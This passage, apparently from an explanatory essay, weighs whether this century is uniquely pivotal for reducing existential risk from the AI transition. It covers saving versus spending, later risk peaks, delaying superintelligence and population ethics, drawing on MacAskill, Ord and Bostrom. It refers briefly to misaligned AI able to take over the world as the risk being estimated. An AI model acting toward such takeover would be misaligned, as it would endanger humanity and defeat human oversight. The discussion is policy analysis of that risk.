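| Halving it costs ten times as much in the transition | 10 times as much |
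| Halving it costs a hundred times as much in the transition | The same |

In the last row, removing a percentage point of risk costs the same in both periods, so the century is dangerous but not pivotal. A government rich enough to remove the whole risk could still do far more good during the transition than later, but not more good per dollar.

Nobody has measured how much effort these risk reductions take. The last row looks too pessimistic, because a large risk usually includes some parts that are easy to remove, while a risk of 0.1% may consist of rare failures that people have already tried to prevent. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* mentions that AI researchers may solve the easiest alignment problems first and then find further progress harder. If so, early work reduces risk more than the same amount of later work. But the paper also points out that people who work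 before the right kind of AI exists may study the wrong designs, and their results may not apply to later systems.

MacAskill gives some more general reasons to think that influence is relatively easy to gain at present. Today's civilisation is tiny compared with one that might fill the galaxy, so a given sum is an unusually large share of all resources. Everyone also lives close enough to communicate almost instantly. These advantages are real, but they might last for thousands of years, since people could remain on Earth or within the Solar System for a long time. They are therefore reasons to think our era is more influential than the distant future, but not that this century is more influential than the next.

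He considers rapid growth a better argument, since the present pace can't last. A fast-growing civilisation makes more inventions per century, so it is more likely to find a decisive one. But speed also makes influence harder to use, because long-term plans fail when technology changes unpredictably. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that Robert Kennedy, who helped manage the Cuban Missile Crisis, thought leaders would probably have taken much riskier actions if they had had 24 hours instead of 13 days. If the AI transition similarly shortens the time for decisions, preparation may be easy beforehand but nearly impossible once the crisis begins.

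### Should people save their resources for later?

MacAskill thinks later donors will do more good mainly because they will know more. In one of his examples, people today have a 60% chance of choosing the right project and their successors an 80% chance, so waiting makes each dollar a third more effective. That gain would matter if reducing risk cost the same in both periods, but it would easily be outweighed if reducing risk were a hundred times cheaper today.

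Compound interest is harder to outweigh. At 5% a year, money grows a hundredfold in about 94 years, so a donor could wait out the transition and make up for the whole advantage of spending during it. But the cost of reducing risk would probably rise as the world got richer. If returns exceed world growth by one percentage point, the donor's share of the world's wealth takes about 460 years to grow a hundredfold. The fund would also be useless if humanity died out in the meantime. And if everyone waited, the savings could only reduce a remaining risk of 0.1% per century. Under these assumptions, saving until after the peak is a poor plan.

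Saving for a later stage of the transition makes more sense. Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest in the weeks or months after a system first reaches general human-level abilities, because researchers could study the real system and use its help. Money and skilled people might then achieve more in a month than they can in a year now. Forethought considers a related argument for putting off every problem except alignment, because an aligned superintelligence could solve the others. For example, searching for new drugs by hand is less worthwhile if AI will soon do it much faster. People can't leave alignment to an aligned superintelligence, though they may be able to leave part of it to weaker systems.

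How long to save depends on when the transition will come. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives a median date of 2038 for AI powerful enough to take over the world if misaligned, with an 80% interval running from 3 years to 100. Such a wide range leaves room for slow projects such as training students or founding a research field. Ord's example is Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage charitable giving and which has since attracted more than 10,000 members.

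Suppose a training programme would produce five times as much safety work as its founders could, but only after 2038. On Ord's median date for AI's arrival, the programme has an even chance of producing that work in time, so on average it yields 2.5 times as much useful work as the founders would. The advantage is smaller if work is more valuable when AI arrives early and people are unprepared. If early arrival makes work three times as valuable, the founders' own work is worth 2 units on average, while the programme's is still worth 2.5. Ord recommends that governments and academics prepare more for an early arrival, but he worries that AI risk specialists may be betting too heavily on one.

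### What if a larger peak follows?

So far we have assumed that the later risk is low and constant. But later technologies or a war between AI-run powers could produce a second peak, which would change the comparison. Suppose that humanity faces a 10% risk in the AI transition and a 30% risk some time afterwards, and is then safe.

| Project | Chance of surviving both peaks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 × 0.70 = 63.0% |
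| Cut the first risk by a tenth, to 9% | 0.91 × 0.70 = 63.7% |
| Cut the second risk by a tenth, to 27% | 0.90 × 0.73 = 65.7% |

Cutting the second risk is worth nearly four times as much as cutting the first (2.7 points against 0.7), even after allowing for the chance that humanity never reaches the second. The AI transition would be a dangerous time and a very good time to reduce risk, but the later peak would be more pivotal. The first peak is the most pivotal time only if no larger peak follows it.

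The second peak can be more pivotal than the first even if it is not certain to come. If it has a probability *q* of coming, and there is no later danger if it doesn't, cutting the second risk by a tenth is worth more than cutting the first by a tenth whenever *q* is above one in three. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance of a 30% peak later should therefore not call the AI transition the most pivotal time, even though they think a later peak probably won't come.

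This comparison assumes that both cuts cost the same and that people today can make either, but often they can't. If nobody knows which technology will cause the second peak, money spent on it now may achieve nothing, and the best people can do is pass on resources and good institutions. To allow for this, MacAskill considers a weaker claim that compares the present only with the next thousand years, because people may be unable to send resources any further. A larger peak in a million years would then not affect what anyone should do today.

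The outcome of the first peak might also determine the height of the second. Forethought expects success on one challenge to correlate with success on others, since AI that improved people's collective reasoning would also help them avoid later mistakes. Suppose that everyone who survives the transition has an aligned superintelligence, which cuts the second risk from 30% to 3%. Reducing the first risk by a tenth is then worth about 3.6 times as much as reducing the second by a tenth. Whether this century is uniquely pivotal therefore depends again on how well superintelligence would protect people afterwards.

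### Does delay help if AI is both the danger and the way out?

If aligned superintelligence would end the other dangers, people who postpone it gain time to make it safe but remain exposed to everything else. Suppose that building it now carries a 10% risk of extinction and that other sources carry 0.1% a year until it exists. Building it now gives a 90% chance of survival. If a year's work would reduce the AI risk by *d*, waiting a year gives a chance of

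0.999 × (0.9 + *d*)

This is higher than 90% if *d* is more than about 0.09 percentage points. The threshold is slightly below the 0.1% background risk because the other dangers matter only in the 90% of cases where superintelligence would have turned out well.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* puts the actual improvement far above this threshold. It guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have carried a 50% risk and that alignment would take about fifty years to solve, so each year of work removes about one percentage point. It puts the total risk from nuclear war, climate change, natural disasters and other state risks at only 0.003% a year. Dangerous new technologies other than AI add more. Using Ord's estimates, the paper gives them a combined risk of about 8% this century, or roughly 0.08 points a year if spread evenly. Delaying superintelligence by a year for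 more alignment work would still remove about twelve times as much risk as it added.

The paper does not conclude that people should wait for centuries. Alignment work will probably yield less each year as the easier problems run out, while other technologies keep becoming more dangerous. Suppose alignment work cuts the AI risk by a tenth of its current level every year, starting from 10%, and other dangers stay at 0.1% a year. Waiting then increases the chance of survival for about 22 years, from 90% to about 97%, by which time the AI risk has fallen to 1%. If the other dangers were 1% a year, waiting would help for only one year.

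Nobody knows how quickly alignment work reduces risk, and one point a year is a guess based on two other guesses. Delay may also produce no useful work. Bostrom warns that a pause could drive development into secret or military programmes, or let computing power accumulate and then cause a sudden, uncontrolled leap. In such cases *d* could be negative. He also thinks that AI just below human level could make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people to build bioweapons, which would make waiting at that stage riskier. That favours a short pause late in development, if developers can stop at that point.

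People could also make delay safer by slowing down other dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, an approach called differential technological development. They could then spend longer on alignment. This would require much international agreement, which the paper warns could become much harder to reach if there were war or relations between states worsened.

The possibility of delay complicates the claim that *this* century is pivotal. If governments postponed superintelligence until 2150, the peak of risk would move to the next century, and people living then would have a better opportunity to reduce it than people today. This century would then have been influential mainly because people chose to wait.

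### Would the saved future be good, and would its absence be a loss?

Every figure in units of *v* assumes that a century of survival is worth having. Suppose a surviving civilisation has an 80% chance of being worth 1 and a 20% chance of being worth −1, because it contains more misery than happiness. Survival is then worth 0.6 on average, so every reduction in extinction risk has 40% less long-run value than it would if survival were certain to be worth 1. Reducing the risk would have no long-run value if the two outcomes were equally likely, and would do harm if the bad one were more likely.

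Most people would put the odds that humanity's survival is good well above even, but MacAskill lists its expected value among the questions that have received very little study. The calculation may also have to include other species. Crisp notes in *Would Extinction be so Bad?* that some of the catastrophes people associate with the hinge of history might end all sentient life on the planet. Uncertainty about whether survival is good is a reason to put some resources into learning more before using the rest, provided the learning can finish before the peak of risk.

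The second ethical premise is that preventing future lives from existing is a loss. Even without this premise, a project that reduces extinction risk by one percentage point saves 80 million of today's eight billion people in expectation. If the project cost $100 billion, which is an optimistic estimate, it would spend $1,250 per life saved. If people have 40 years left on average, that is about $31 per year of life, compared with the $100 that Thorstad estimates for the best health charities. The project would remain the better choice unless it cost more than about three times the estimate.

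Giving up the premise does not remove the contrast between centuries either. In a population of 8 billion, cutting a 10% risk by a tenth saves 80 million existing people in expectation, a hundred times as many as the same relative cut to a 0.1% risk in a later century with the same population. But the value of the cut no longer grows as the later risk falls, because the number of existing people saved is the same whether humanity would go on to last a thousand centuries or a million.

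The best time to build superintelligence is very different on the two views. Bostrom considers only people who already exist and assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 years if it goes well. Building it immediately then increases their life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. If the risk is 10%, delay benefits them only if each year of safety work lowers it by more than about 2.2 percentage points, because 2.5% of them die every year. The threshold for long-run survival was 0.09 points. If safety work lowers the risk by one point a year, someone who cares about humanity's long-run survival should wait, while someone who counts only the life expectancy of existing people should build superintelligence at once. Bostrom does not present building at once as the right answer overall, and he left the long-run view for future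 work.

A person can also regard extinction as a loss for reasons that don't depend on the happiness of people who will never be born. *High risk, low reward* mentions several, including humanity's unfinished projects and the end of every culture and of all art and science. These reasons make extinction worse than the deaths of eight billion people alone. But the loss of an unfinished project would not obviously be a million times greater if humanity could have lasted a million times longer, so it is hard to see how these reasons could make a one-percentage-point cut in risk worth 10,000 centuries.
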